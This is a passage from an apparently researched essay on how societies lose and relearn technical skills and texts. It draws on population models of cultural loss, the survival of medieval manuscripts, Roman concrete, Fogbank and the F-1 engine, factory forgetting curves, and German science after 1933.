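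### Henrich's reply

Henrich and eight co-authors replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016). They agree that children learn first from their parents but say that learners later turn to anyone who is clearly better. Young Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for a mix of the two. If only a share *p* of learning comes from the best practitioner and the rest from parents, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*, which slows any change but leaves the critical population unchanged.

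That result assumes that children who copy a parent do as well as the parent on average. If they fall short too, keeping the skill takes more people, but not vastly more. As long as enough learners copy the best practitioner, that person's successor will come from among them. If half of all learners did so, a threshold of 616 would at most double. The reply is therefore convincing on this point, unless hardly anyone copies someone outside the family.

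Henrich and colleagues also object that the negative studies used census figures. Many hunter-gatherers visit, trade with and marry into neighbouring groups, so the effective population may be far larger than the band or language group counted in a census. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since few researchers have measured who learns from whom. It also weakens the positive results that rest on census figures.

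The reply left Tasmania for a separate paper, so it did not settle what the islanders had lost. Neither side thinks population is the only influence on technology, but they disagree about how often people outside a laboratory seek out the best practitioner and whether effective population explains real differences between toolkits. One difficulty is that "complexity" has several meanings. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, note that some models define it as how useful a practice is, others as how hard it is to copy, and others as how many elements it has. Fieldworkers usually count tools and their parts, which may be a poor measure of how hard a craft is to learn. For now, Henrich's model is a plausible account of how a shortage of learners could erode a skill, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened.

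### The Polar Inuit and their kayaks

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of loss. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) repeats the story from an earlier paper by Robert Boyd and others. In the mid-nineteenth century, European explorers found that the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks, bows and arrows, pronged fishing spears and an igloo entrance that kept the heat in, but no longer knew how to make them. They said that an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the elders who knew how.

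In the 1860s a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in Canada, led by a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq, settled among them and taught them to build kayaks and use bows again. The return of these skills is fairly well documented because one of Qitdlarssuaq's companions lived long enough to tell the explorer Knud Rasmussen about the journey.

The date of the loss is uncertain. The British explorer John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no kayaks, so an epidemic in the 1820s can't have been the original cause, though an earlier one might have been. Alternatively, colder summers may have left so little open water that kayaks were no longer worth building, and the knowledge then died with the last people who had built one. In that case, falling demand would have started the loss, as with the British potters, and deaths would only have completed it.

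Either way, people who remembered what a kayak was for still couldn't make one until somebody showed them how. The Banks Islanders, in the south-west Pacific, may have had less help in relearning to build canoes. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that the islanders had lost the skill and had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century. Their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local islands. Henrich warns that Rivers's evidence is too limited to favour any one model.

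### Why specialists raise the stakes

Most adults in a small Arctic community shared many of the same skills. In a more specialized society, each person has only a small share of the society's skills. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) simulates both kinds of society to see which keeps more skills when its population shrinks.

In their model, each person has a small chance of inventing a new "tool", which can stand for any cultural trait. Most inventions never catch on. Established tools can also die out by chance, more often when fewer people know them or when the group has more tools to remember. An unspecialized population shares one set of tools, while a specialized population is divided into guilds that don't know each other's tools.

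With 1,000 people, ten guilds maintain about 3,540 tools between them, compared with 2,850 in an unspecialized population, because nobody has to remember everything. Below about 813 people, the unspecialized population maintains more. When the researchers cut both populations from 1,000 to 200, the guilds kept about 170 tools, or 5% of their stock, while the unspecialized population kept 850, or 30%. Each guild had shrunk from 100 members to 20, too few to preserve many tools or invent replacements.

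In a second comparison, Ben-Oren and colleagues started each society at a size that suited it, with 2,500 people in the guilds and 300 in the unspecialized population, and again reduced both to 200. The guilds kept 1% of their tools and the unspecialized population kept 68%. The specialists did even worse than in the first comparison, but this one wasn't fair to them, because the guilds lost 92% of their people while the unspecialized population lost only a third.

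In the model, specialized populations also retain fewer tools when conditions keep changing, even if nobody dies. The researchers switched conditions back and forth between two environments, so that most tools invented in one were useless in the other and more likely to be forgotten there. Ten guilds with 1,000 people then averaged about 1,700 tools, compared with 2,150 for the unspecialized population. A long power failure would be a similar switch, since it would make many skills useless until the electricity came back.

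The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to real societies. The model's populations lose most of their tools because they stay at 200 people for very long, and the losses would be smaller if the survivors soon had large families. Survivors also can't retrain in another guild or read a manual. Other simplifications make specialization look safer than it is, because all ten guilds are the same size and lose the same share of members, while a real epidemic could wipe out a small but essential group, such as a society's healers.

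Models also differ on how much population size matters. In Henrich's equation, a modest fall in population makes little difference unless the group is near its threshold. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulated groups that exchange migrants and combine their inventions, and found that small changes in population had disproportionate effects on the number of cultural traits. Only better measurements of real crafts could show which model is more accurate.

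### Forgetting what nobody practises

People can also lose a skill while all the experts are still alive. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues simulated this to test a theory about Neanderthals. Some archaeologists think that certain Neanderthal groups couldn't make fire and lit their campfires from wildfires instead. Evidence of campfires is rarer from cold periods, when there was less lightning. But wildfires never stopped entirely, so the researchers examined whether a group could have forgotten how to use them.

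The simulated group starts with between 3 and 60 experts. In years without a wildfire, experts forget the skill and their number shrinks. When a wildfire comes, the remaining experts use the skill and their number immediately returns to its maximum. If fewer than one expert is left by then, the group has lost the skill for good.

Under these rules, the longest gap a group can survive is its forgetting time multiplied by the natural logarithm of its maximum number of experts. The forgetting time is how long the number of experts takes to drop to about 37% of the maximum. With 43 experts and a forgetting time of four years, the limit is 15 years. Doubling the experts would extend it to only about 18 years, but doubling the forgetting time would extend it to 30.

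The irregularity of the fires had the most effect on whether the skill survived, and the number of experts had the least. When fires came at nearly regular intervals, the group with 43 experts could keep the skill for 1,000 years even if the intervals were almost 15 years long. When the intervals varied by about a third of their average, the average had to be nine years or less. With the most irregular fires the researchers tried, the average had to be about three years, because a single very long gap was enough to end the skill.

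That ranking depends partly on the model's assumption that one remaining expert can instantly retrain everybody, which makes extra experts worth less than they would be if teaching took years. The forgetting times come from studies of living people, including tests of how well trainees remembered cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and other skills may last longer. The basic result is still believable for skills people need only in rare emergencies. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues suggest regular practice days for disaster skills, and more attention to them where disasters become less predictable.

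The paper cites a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups, five of which could not make fire when ethnographers studied them. The northern Aché of Paraguay remembered only parts of the old method, although the southern Aché could still use it. The Warlpiri of Australia relied entirely on factory-made matches, so they would have been in difficulty if the supply had stopped.

### Chains of students

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. In a typical design, a student learns a task and then serves as the example for the next student, and so on. Each step counts as a generation, so researchers can watch a skill improve or decay in an afternoon.

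An experiment published in 2014 by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others supports the idea that having more people to learn from helps preserve a skill. An expert taught the first students to tie knots, and the skill then passed down chains with either one or five people in each generation. The skill survived for more generations in the chains of five. In the same project, students learning to edit images mostly copied whoever had scored best, much as learners do in Henrich's model.

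A larger study found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked 543 students in Australia to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Each chain had eight generations, and the students in it saw one, two or four planes from the generation before. Those who saw more planes had proportionately more time to study them. In a separate condition, students worked alone and made eight planes each.

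Between the first generation and the eighth, the average distance rose by 1.21 m in the chains with one model. It rose by only 0.22 m with two models and fell by 0.23 m with four, and neither change was statistically significant. People working alone gained 1.38 m. But the larger groups started with an advantage, because the best of four planes usually flew farther than a single plane.

Fay and colleagues suspect that students with four planes to study had too much to remember, though they describe this explanation as exploratory. Ratings of photographs showed that students favoured the better planes but copied less exactly when they had seen more planes.

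The two experiments may have had different results because Muthukrishna's students could see the scores and concentrate on the best example, while Fay's had to look at every plane. The task may also have mattered, since knots are hard to work out alone, whereas most students have made a paper plane before and can improve one by trial and error. Having more experts may therefore help only when learners can tell who is best and spend enough time with that person, both of which Henrich's model assumes.

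Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, tested how much a teacher helps people learn to tie knots. They chose two easy knots and two hard ones. First, 155 students practised from pictures and a finished example. Forty who had mastered a knot became teachers, and the other 115 had up to 30 minutes to learn a new knot. Some got only the finished knot and a picture of it, some also got step-by-step pictures, and some got all of this and a teacher. Judges scored the results from 1 to 5, with 5 for a perfect knot.

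| Knot | Finished knot only | With step-by-step pictures | With pictures and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Bend (easy) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved Clinch (easy) | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.80 |
| Trucker's Hitch (hard) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Purcell Prusik Loop (hard) | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

Nearly everyone managed the easy knots, so a teacher could add little. A teacher made a large difference on the hardest knot, where the pictures did not help. Each average comes from only about ten learners, so the drop from 2.67 to 2.00 may well be due to chance. The pictures also showed only string and rings, without hands or written explanations, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap between learning from pictures and learning from a teacher.

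The teachers had learned from the same pictures earlier in the class, although they could ask the experimenter for help. If a few people can learn a skill from instructions, they can apparently teach it to many who couldn't learn it that way. But the study covered only one step from teacher to learner, so it can't show whether people would still have been able to tie the knots after several more.

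### From a classroom to an industry

Experiments on students are useful for the narrow question of what difference a teacher makes. The experimenter can add a teacher and leave everything else the same, which an archaeologist can't do. If a teacher helps with a knot that takes half an hour, a teacher would probably help with welding too.

A chain of students learning to tie knots can't show how large the effect would be in an industry. One student can learn a whole knot, but making a gas turbine takes designers, foundry workers and machinists who each know a different part of the job, as well as tools and alloys from other firms whose workers have their own skills. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an industry loses one of these groups of workers and keeps the rest. It also can't show whether a less skilled generation of apprentices would catch up through years of practice,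 as Vaesen and colleagues think people often do.

Training colleges could provide better evidence. If examiners scored welds by instructors and their trainees on the same scale for several years, they could estimate Henrich's α (how far trainees typically fall short of their instructors) and β (how much trainees vary) for at least one modern trade.

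## How much written knowledge survives, and whether it can be used

When nobody is left to teach a skill, people have to learn it from what earlier practitioners wrote. This requires a surviving copy and a reader who can follow it. Researchers know much more about how often copies survive than about how often they are enough to learn from. Some of the best evidence on survival comes from medieval tales of knights and heroes, because scholars have been cataloguing the manuscripts since the nineteenth century.

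### Estimating how many books are missing

In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) counted 3,648 surviving manuscripts of 799 such works in six languages. To estimate how many works had vanished, they borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting.

The rarest works are the most informative. In the six languages together, 326 works survive in one manuscript and 143 in exactly two. When so many works are one fire away from disappearing, others have probably disappeared already. If *f*₁ is the number of works with one manuscript and *f*₂ the number with two, the estimated number of lost works is about

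*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

That makes about 1,170 works originally, of which 68% survive, with a margin of 63% to 74%.

The formula follows from how chance distributes surviving manuscripts among works. Suppose every work has *m* surviving manuscripts on average. For each work with none, there should then be about *m* works with one and *m*²/2 works with two. Squaring the number of works with one manuscript and dividing by twice the number with two gives 1, the number of works with none. In reality some tales were far more popular than others, which makes the formula underestimate the number of lost works, so 68% is an upper limit on survival. Applying the formula to each language separately and adding the results gives about 1,290 original works, which would lower the share surviving to 62%.

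The researchers also estimated that scholars would need to find about 37,000 more manuscripts before they could expect to have seen every lost work at least once. This means at least 40,600 manuscripts once existed and at most 9% survive. Book historians had reached a similar figure, about 7%, by checking which books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist.

These are stories, and nobody has made a comparable count for technical manuals. A builder's handbook might have had fewer readers than a romance about King Arthur, or the readers might have taken better care of it.

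### Why some languages kept more

| Language | Works known | Manuscripts known | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 81% | 19% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 79% | 15% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 77% | 17% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 54% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 49% | 8% |
| English | 69 | 176 | 39% | 5% |

The English figure is the least reliable because only eight English works survive in exactly two manuscripts. If scholars found a second manuscript for each of two works that now have only one, the estimate would rise from 39% to 46%.

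French has the most manuscripts but has lost nearly half its works, and Kestemont and colleagues think this is because the copies were spread unevenly across works. If 9% of copies survive at random, a literature of ten works with ten copies each keeps about six works. A literature with 91 copies of one work and one copy of each of nine others keeps about two, although it also started with ten works and 100 copies. French resembled the second case, with a few very popular works and many rare ones, while Irish and Icelandic copies were spread much more evenly.

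The team compares this evenness to island wildlife, where species also tend to have more similar population sizes, and the University of Oxford (2022) announced the result as a sign that islands helped to preserve culture. But English literature also came from an island and survived worst of all, while German literature survived well on the mainland. Irish and Icelandic scribes kept copying books by hand into modern times, so readers there may have had more reason to look after old ones. Evenness clearly affects survival mathematically, but the evidence for an island effect is weak.

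A translation is another kind of spare copy. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues matched stories across French and Dutch in *Saved in translation?* (2026) and found that those told in both languages were less likely to disappear altogether. For example, the French *Chanson de Basin* is lost, but a very similar story survives in Dutch as *Karel ende Elegast*.

### What happens when copying stops

Counting surviving manuscripts treats one from 1200 the same as one from 1450, although the older one has had 250 more years in which to burn or rot. It also ignores that scribes needed an existing copy to make a new one. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) addresses both problems with a birth-and-death model, an approach Michael Weitzman pioneered in the 1980s. In this model, each manuscript has a chance λ (lambda) of being copied and a chance μ (mu) of being lost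 each year.

While copying continues, the average number of manuscripts descended from one original is *e*^((λ−μ)*t*) after *t* years. Once copying stops, the number shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−μ*t*). The researchers simulated 250 years of copying, roughly from 1200 to the arrival of printing, followed by 250 years of losses alone. In the revised version, *On the transmission of texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2026), the rates that best match the surviving French tales are about λ = 0.032 for copying and μ = 0.014 for loss. At these rates, one original leads to an average of 90 manuscripts by the time copying stops, and fewer than three of them remain 250 years later.

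Many works are lost early, which the average doesn't show. A work that starts as a single manuscript may be lost before anyone copies it. At these rates, the chance that the work eventually dies out is μ/λ, or 44%, even if scribes never stop copying. Starting with three manuscripts reduces this to 0.44³, or about 8%. Camps and colleagues call the early years a "danger zone" and suggest that authors could improve a work's chances by having several copies made quickly.

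After copying stops, half the remaining manuscripts disappear about every 50 years. (The 2026 paper gives 22 years, apparently because it uses base-10 logarithms where the formula needs natural ones.) At that rate, 1,000 copies would fall to about one after 500 years, and 2,000 copies would take only 50 years longer. A large stock therefore helps texts survive longer, but much less than continued copying does.

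The researchers tried three histories: one in which the rates stayed constant, one in which interest in each work faded, and one in which a crisis destroyed half the manuscripts midway. Between 42% and 66% of works and between 1.4% and 4.4% of manuscripts survived. The crisis version kept slightly more works than the constant one. This doesn't mean that crises do no harm, because the team fitted the rates separately for each history, which gave the crisis version a lower everyday loss rate to make up for the disaster.

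They also applied the ecologists' formula to their simulated manuscripts, and it estimated that 87% of works survived when the true figure was 42%. The error for real French works is probably smaller, because the formula is sensitive to how copies are distributed among works, and the simulation produces too few works with very many copies. Still, the test is a good reason to treat 68% as a maximum. The gap between the methods is also wider for older texts. For Christian writings from Iberia in the third to fifth centuries, a study summarised by the research project LostMa found that at most 67% of texts survive by the first method and perhaps only 20% by the second.

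The model's loss rate is suspiciously high. At 0.014 a year, three-quarters of manuscripts disappear in a century, whereas *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) cites an average of about a quarter from library catalogues. Those catalogues mostly cover religious books in well-run institutions, so losses of knightly tales may well have been higher, but perhaps not three times as high.

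Another problem is that more old manuscripts survive than expected. Godreau, Moins and colleagues, in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?*, calculate that under one set of fitted rates a manuscript from 1450 would be 15 times as likely to survive as one from 1300, yet libraries hold plenty from around 1300. To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of book. Plain working copies are copied more often but wear out, while handsome library copies stay on the shelf and are rarely copied. Their first fit assumes that every surviving book is a library copy and that such copies never perish, so it doesn't test the idea. The distinction is still sensible, because an archive that locks up its only copy protects the text but doesn't help anyone learn from it, while a workshop manual teaches people but wears out with use.

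### Fifty copies in one building

If each copy of a text independently has a 9% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of *n* copies survives is 1 − 0.91ⁿ. That is 61% for ten copies and 99% for fifty. The chance is lower when copies are stored together, because one fire can destroy them all.

Suppose instead that all the copies are in one library. The library has a 30% chance of surviving, and each book in a surviving library has a 30% chance of its own. Any single copy still has a 9% chance overall (0.3 × 0.3), but extra copies now help much less:

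| Copies | Chance the work survives if risks are independent | Chance if all copies share one library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 29% |
| 25 | 91% | 30% |
| 50 | 99% | 30% |

If all the copies are in one library, the work is no more likely to survive than the library is. Dividing the fifty copies between two libraries raises the work's chance of survival to 51%, and dividing them among ten raises it to 94%, provided that each library's survival is independent of the others'.

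Copies kept in different places are often lost to the same cause. Camps and colleagues report that 91% of the books listed in medieval catalogues have been lost in England, and 72% in France. English monasteries had many separate libraries, but Henry VIII closed them all within a few years, and their books were scattered. Many French religious houses lasted until the Revolution, when the state seized their books and put them in national collections. Copies can also share a material. The early Frankish kings issued charters on papyrus, and nearly all of them have perished, wherever they were stored. A modern archive that keeps all its copies in a single digital format has a similar weakness, even if it stores them in many buildings.

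Famous fires probably did less damage than people often assume. *Hoe taai zijn boeken?* ("How tough are books?"; Kestemont, 2026) argues this in an essay that ranges from Alexandria to medieval Baghdad and the London Blitz. A fire wipes out a work only if no copy survives elsewhere, and ordinary neglect had already made many works that rare.

### How Greek and Roman books reached the age of printing

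A Greek or Roman text had to be copied by hand, again and again, for well over a thousand years before anyone could print it. Between about the second and fifth centuries, readers moved from papyrus rolls to bound books with pages. Around the ninth century, scribes in both the Greek and Latin worlds adopted new, smaller handwriting. Texts were lost at each change, because those that nobody transferred to the new form remained only in old copies that fewer people wanted or could easily read. Camps and Randon-Furling acknowledge that models with fixed rates leave out these episodes of mass loss.

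In the Latin West, monasteries did most of the copying after Roman schools and booksellers disappeared. From about 550 to 750, monks copied few pagan authors and sometimes scraped old parchment clean to reuse it. Much of Cicero's *On the Republic* survives only because scholars in 1819 could still read it beneath a commentary on the Psalms. Charlemagne and his successors wanted better-educated clergy, who needed models of good Latin, so ninth-century monasteries copied the classics in large numbers. Even so, nearly all the surviving poems of Catullus descend from one manuscript that turned up in Verona around 1300 and has since disappeared.

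Constantinople, the capital of the Byzantine Empire, never lost its schools for long, and teachers there kept Greek literature in use but narrowed it to the works they taught. Aeschylus wrote at least 70 plays, and the seven that survive are the ones Byzantine readers had settled on. Of the 19 surviving plays by Euripides, ten come from a similar selection. The other nine survive because someone happened to copy part of a complete edition arranged in alphabetical order.

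From the late eighth century to the tenth, patrons in Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs paid for translations of Greek works into Arabic. They wanted medicine, astronomy, mathematics and philosophy, and had little interest in Greek plays or histories. When the physician Hunayn ibn Ishaq could find several manuscripts of a work, he compared them before translating it. He searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for one treatise by the medical writer Galen, and found only about half of it, in Damascus. Arabic translations also preserved texts that were lost in Greek. Of the eight books of Apollonius's *Conics*, a major work of geometry, four survive in Greek, three more survive only in Arabic, and the eighth is lost.

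All three groups copied texts they could use in church, in school or in treating patients. This helped preserve knowledge of grammar, geometry and medicine, but less of the crafts, since most craftsmen learned by working beside a master and few wrote anything down. The Romans did leave one substantial book on building, and its history is a good test of how useful a text is on its own.

### Roman concrete: copying the book without building from it

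The engineer Vitruvius wrote *On Architecture* in the late first century BC. The oldest surviving manuscript dates from around 800, and scribes made dozens more before the first printed edition in the 1480s. During those centuries, builders in western Europe still mixed lime mortar but did not build great concrete vaults like the Pantheon's dome, which is 43 m across. The book survived even though the building practice lapsed. A lack of customers was probably a major reason, as with wheel-made pottery in Britain, because few rulers could pay for a building on that scale.

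Even careful readers struggled with Vitruvius. Einhard, a scholar at Charlemagne's court who had some experience of building, wrote to a pupil about obscure words in the text. He suggested looking at a small casket with ivory columns, made by a colleague in the ancient style, which would show what many of the words meant. Vitruvius's drawings were lost by then or soon afterwards. In one passage, Vitruvius tells builders to correct the apparent sag of a temple platform with *scamilli impares*, roughly "unequal little steps", and refers the reader to a drawing. Without it, architects argued for centuries about what these were.

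The instructions for concrete look clearer. Vitruvius recommends a volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples and, for harbours, two parts of ash to one of lime. For ordinary mortar, he tells builders to slake the lime first, which means letting quicklime (burnt limestone) finish its violent reaction with water before adding it to anything else.

In 2023, a team led by Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that some Roman builders had worked differently. The team studied small white lumps of lime in concrete from a city wall at Privernum, south-east of Rome. Earlier researchers had often attributed such lumps to careless mixing. Their chemistry suggested that they had formed at high temperatures, which would happen if builders added water to a mix that already contained quicklime. The team made concrete this way, cracked it and ran water through the gap. Within weeks,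 dissolved lime from the lumps had recrystallised and sealed the crack, while a version made without quicklime kept leaking.

Pompeii provided more direct evidence. Workers renovating a house there left piles of building material behind when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. In December 2025, Masic and colleagues reported that the dry piles contained quicklime already mixed with volcanic ash, ready for water to be added. This matches the laboratory reconstruction and differs from the usual reading of Vitruvius.

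Vitruvius's book may not be wrong. Masic points out that it mentions heat released during mixing, which could refer to quicklime, and the instruction about slaking may apply only to some jobs. Two sites are also too few to establish what builders did across the empire. But someone with only the text would probably have slaked the lime first and made concrete that set well. Its lack of self-repair might not have become obvious for decades, too late for the builder to learn from the mistake. Roman apprentices could learn the method by watching the mixing, without knowing the chemistry.

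Modern researchers recovered the Roman method of making concrete by examining surviving walls with electron microscopes. People rebuilding after infrastructure loss might not have those microscopes, even if the walls were still standing.

### Ptolemy's *Geography*: a text that did revive a practice

Around 1295, the Byzantine monk Maximus Planudes obtained a copy of the *Geography*, which Ptolemy had written in Alexandria more than 1,100 years earlier. The copy had no maps, but it contained the latitude and longitude of thousands of places and instructions for drawing a curved world on a flat sheet. Planudes had maps drawn from these. Jacopo Angeli translated the text into Latin in the first decade of the fifteenth century, and western European mapmakers, who had not been using a grid of latitude and longitude, began to use one. By the 1480s, printers in Italy and Germany were selling atlases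 based on the *Geography*.

Ptolemy warned that maps become distorted when people copy them from other maps, so he recorded positions as numbers from which a reader could draw a new map. Drawing a map from written instructions is also easier than mixing concrete from them. Planudes already had pen, parchment, geometry and some astronomy, and he could see at once if a coastline looked absurd. Concrete depends on the behaviour of materials that a reader might never have handled, and a poor batch may look fine for years.

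However, wrong numbers survive just as well as correct ones. Ptolemy overestimated the length of the Mediterranean by about half, and mapmakers did not fully correct the error until around 1700, after astronomers had found better ways to measure longitude.

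## Modern losses of technical skill, and reliance on AI

Within one working lifetime, some organisations have lost the ability to make a product they once made, even though modern engineers write down far more than Vitruvius did. Some still had the drawings. Auditors and economists have recorded what it cost to recover these skills, which nobody can do for Roman concrete. But most of the losses happened in rich countries at peace, so the people who recovered the skills had plenty of help.

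### Nuclear weapons and the people who design them

The best-known argument that a modern technology could be forgotten concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that much of what designers know is tacit, so if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted to rebuild them would still have physics textbooks but would have to relearn the engineering, largely by trial and error.

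Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

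The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it seems. The Soviet Union, devastated by war, spent much of the four years producing plutonium, as the two sociologists acknowledge. Even a team with perfect design skills would have had to wait for that plutonium. Britain is a better example because some of its scientists had relevant experience, but it also had to build a new industry.

Designers at the two main American weapons laboratories also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their simulation programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgement. The designers had an obvious interest in saying so, particularly while their field was shrinking. The whole country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, about as many people as could write Linear B at Pylos.

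The paper acknowledges that its findings do not rule out someone building a crude weapon fairly quickly by taking short cuts. The ability to make a sophisticated weapon that works reliably would disappear first.

### Fogbank

The United States has since had to relearn how to make one part of its nuclear weapons. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began refurbishing a submarine-launched warhead called the W76. The work needed a classified material codenamed Fogbank, which the country had stopped making in the early 1990s.

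GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that the weapons agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, that nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and that workers had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. Because the agency had lost most of the documents, people and equipment together, Fogbank is not a clear example of documents surviving without skill.

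The NNSA saw the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. It carried out all three parts badly. The factory, the first new one on the site in 30 years, opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. Money for the pilot plant went to other warheads. The agency shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, even though it had warned in a report on an earlier warhead that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

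In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. A crash effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, and the agency finished that warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

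Los Alamos published its own general explanation in 2009. The old process had depended on an impurity in a raw material, and the modern process removed it. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of the process as they understood it would have left it out.

People still disagree about whether the agency forgot anything. In a Q&A reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe. It said that any new production line for a complex material has such difficulties, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made them worse. Even if it did keep a recipe, it could not make usable Fogbank from it for a while, so the distinction would have mattered little to a customer.

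NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* draws a different lesson from the Los Alamos account, that the NNSA only needed to give the work more emphasis. The dates partly support this, since the NNSA says successful production began in spring 2008, about a year after Code Blue started. But emphasis worked because the NNSA could call on several national laboratories and commercial firms, and a town with the same recipe and determination would have failed without them.

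### Blueprints for a moon rocket

The F-1 engine, which lifted the Saturn V moon rocket, is a better test of what documents can do. A NASA team took apart an engine from storage, scanned its parts and test-fired one section of it, and nobody went on to build a new F-1. *Technically Lost*, an essay on how technologies disappear, reports that all the design documents survived, but it overstates what happened when it says that NASA had to re-engineer the engine almost entirely in 2013.

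The team did learn what the blueprints had left out. Workers had built each engine by hand, and each had quirks that no one had written down. The original engineers had revised and retested each part until it was good enough, without always understanding why the final version worked. Some bolts needed special tools. Many ordinary components for the rocket as a whole were no longer sold, so even perfect drawings would have specified parts that nobody made.

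NASA's engineers could fill many of these gaps because they had the engine itself. A surviving machine holds information that its designers never recorded, so people rebuilding an industry have a reason to keep broken equipment instead of melting it down.

### How quickly a factory forgets

Fogbank and the F-1 went out of production altogether. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examines what happens when a factory keeps going but slows down, using Lockheed's records of the labour that went into its TriStar airliner. Lockheed built about 250 TriStars between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s.

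At first, Lockheed's hours of labour per aircraft fell steeply, as they usually do when workers gain practice. Then demand collapsed. Lockheed delivered about 40 aircraft in 1974 but fewer than ten in 1978, and the hours per aircraft rose again. An ordinary learning curve cannot explain the rise, because it assumes that efficiency depends on the total number of aircraft a firm has built, which never falls.

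Benkard therefore let experience wear off. In the model, the factory's experience in month *t* is

*E*ₜ = δ*E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

where *q* is the number of aircraft built in a month and δ (delta) is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. His estimate of δ was about 0.96. That sounds like slow forgetting, but 0.96¹² is 0.61, so the factory lost 39% of its experience in a year.

If output stays constant, experience settles at *q*/(1 − δ), so a factory has to keep building to maintain its skill. One that builds 40 aircraft a year ends up with about 83 aircraft's worth of experience. One that builds eight a year ends up with about 17, even if it has built hundreds in the past.

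Layoffs probably explain much of the loss, since workers who leave take their experience with them. Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the aircraft in the late 1970s, so Benkard had to estimate how much of the old experience carried over to it. Rates of forgetting are hard to estimate even without such a change. In 1990, Linda Argote and colleagues estimated that American shipyards building Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, lost 25% of their experience each month. Peter Thompson reanalyzed the case in 2007 with better data and estimated a monthly loss of roughly 4% to 6%.

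All of these firms could still build their products, though more slowly and at greater cost, and Lockheed became more efficient again when orders picked up. A few months of disruption after infrastructure loss might therefore do only modest damage to a factory's skills, if most of the workforce came back.

### Do people matter more than buildings?

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed laboratories and lecture halls. Some departments lost many people but few buildings, and others the reverse. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these differences to compare the two kinds of loss in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

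When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output of scientific publications fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments normally differ.) Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals.

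The loss of outstanding scientists did particular harm because they had attracted other good researchers. Departments that lost them made weaker appointments afterwards, so a department might not recover even after filling every vacant post.

The comparison does not show that people always matter more than equipment. A mathematician in 1935 needed a blackboard and a library, whereas the staff of a modern chip factory could do very little without machines that only a handful of firms can make. German university buildings also recovered quickly partly because the economy was booming, and industries that had survived or quickly restarted could supply bricks, glass and instruments.

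Waldinger also measured the losses of individual departments, and science as a whole lost less because many of the dismissed scientists carried on working in Britain and the United States. Scientists killed in a pandemic could not continue their work elsewhere, so in profile B, where many people die but infrastructure survives, the lasting damage to research could be worse than it was in Germany.

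### The recovery of Japan's bombed cities

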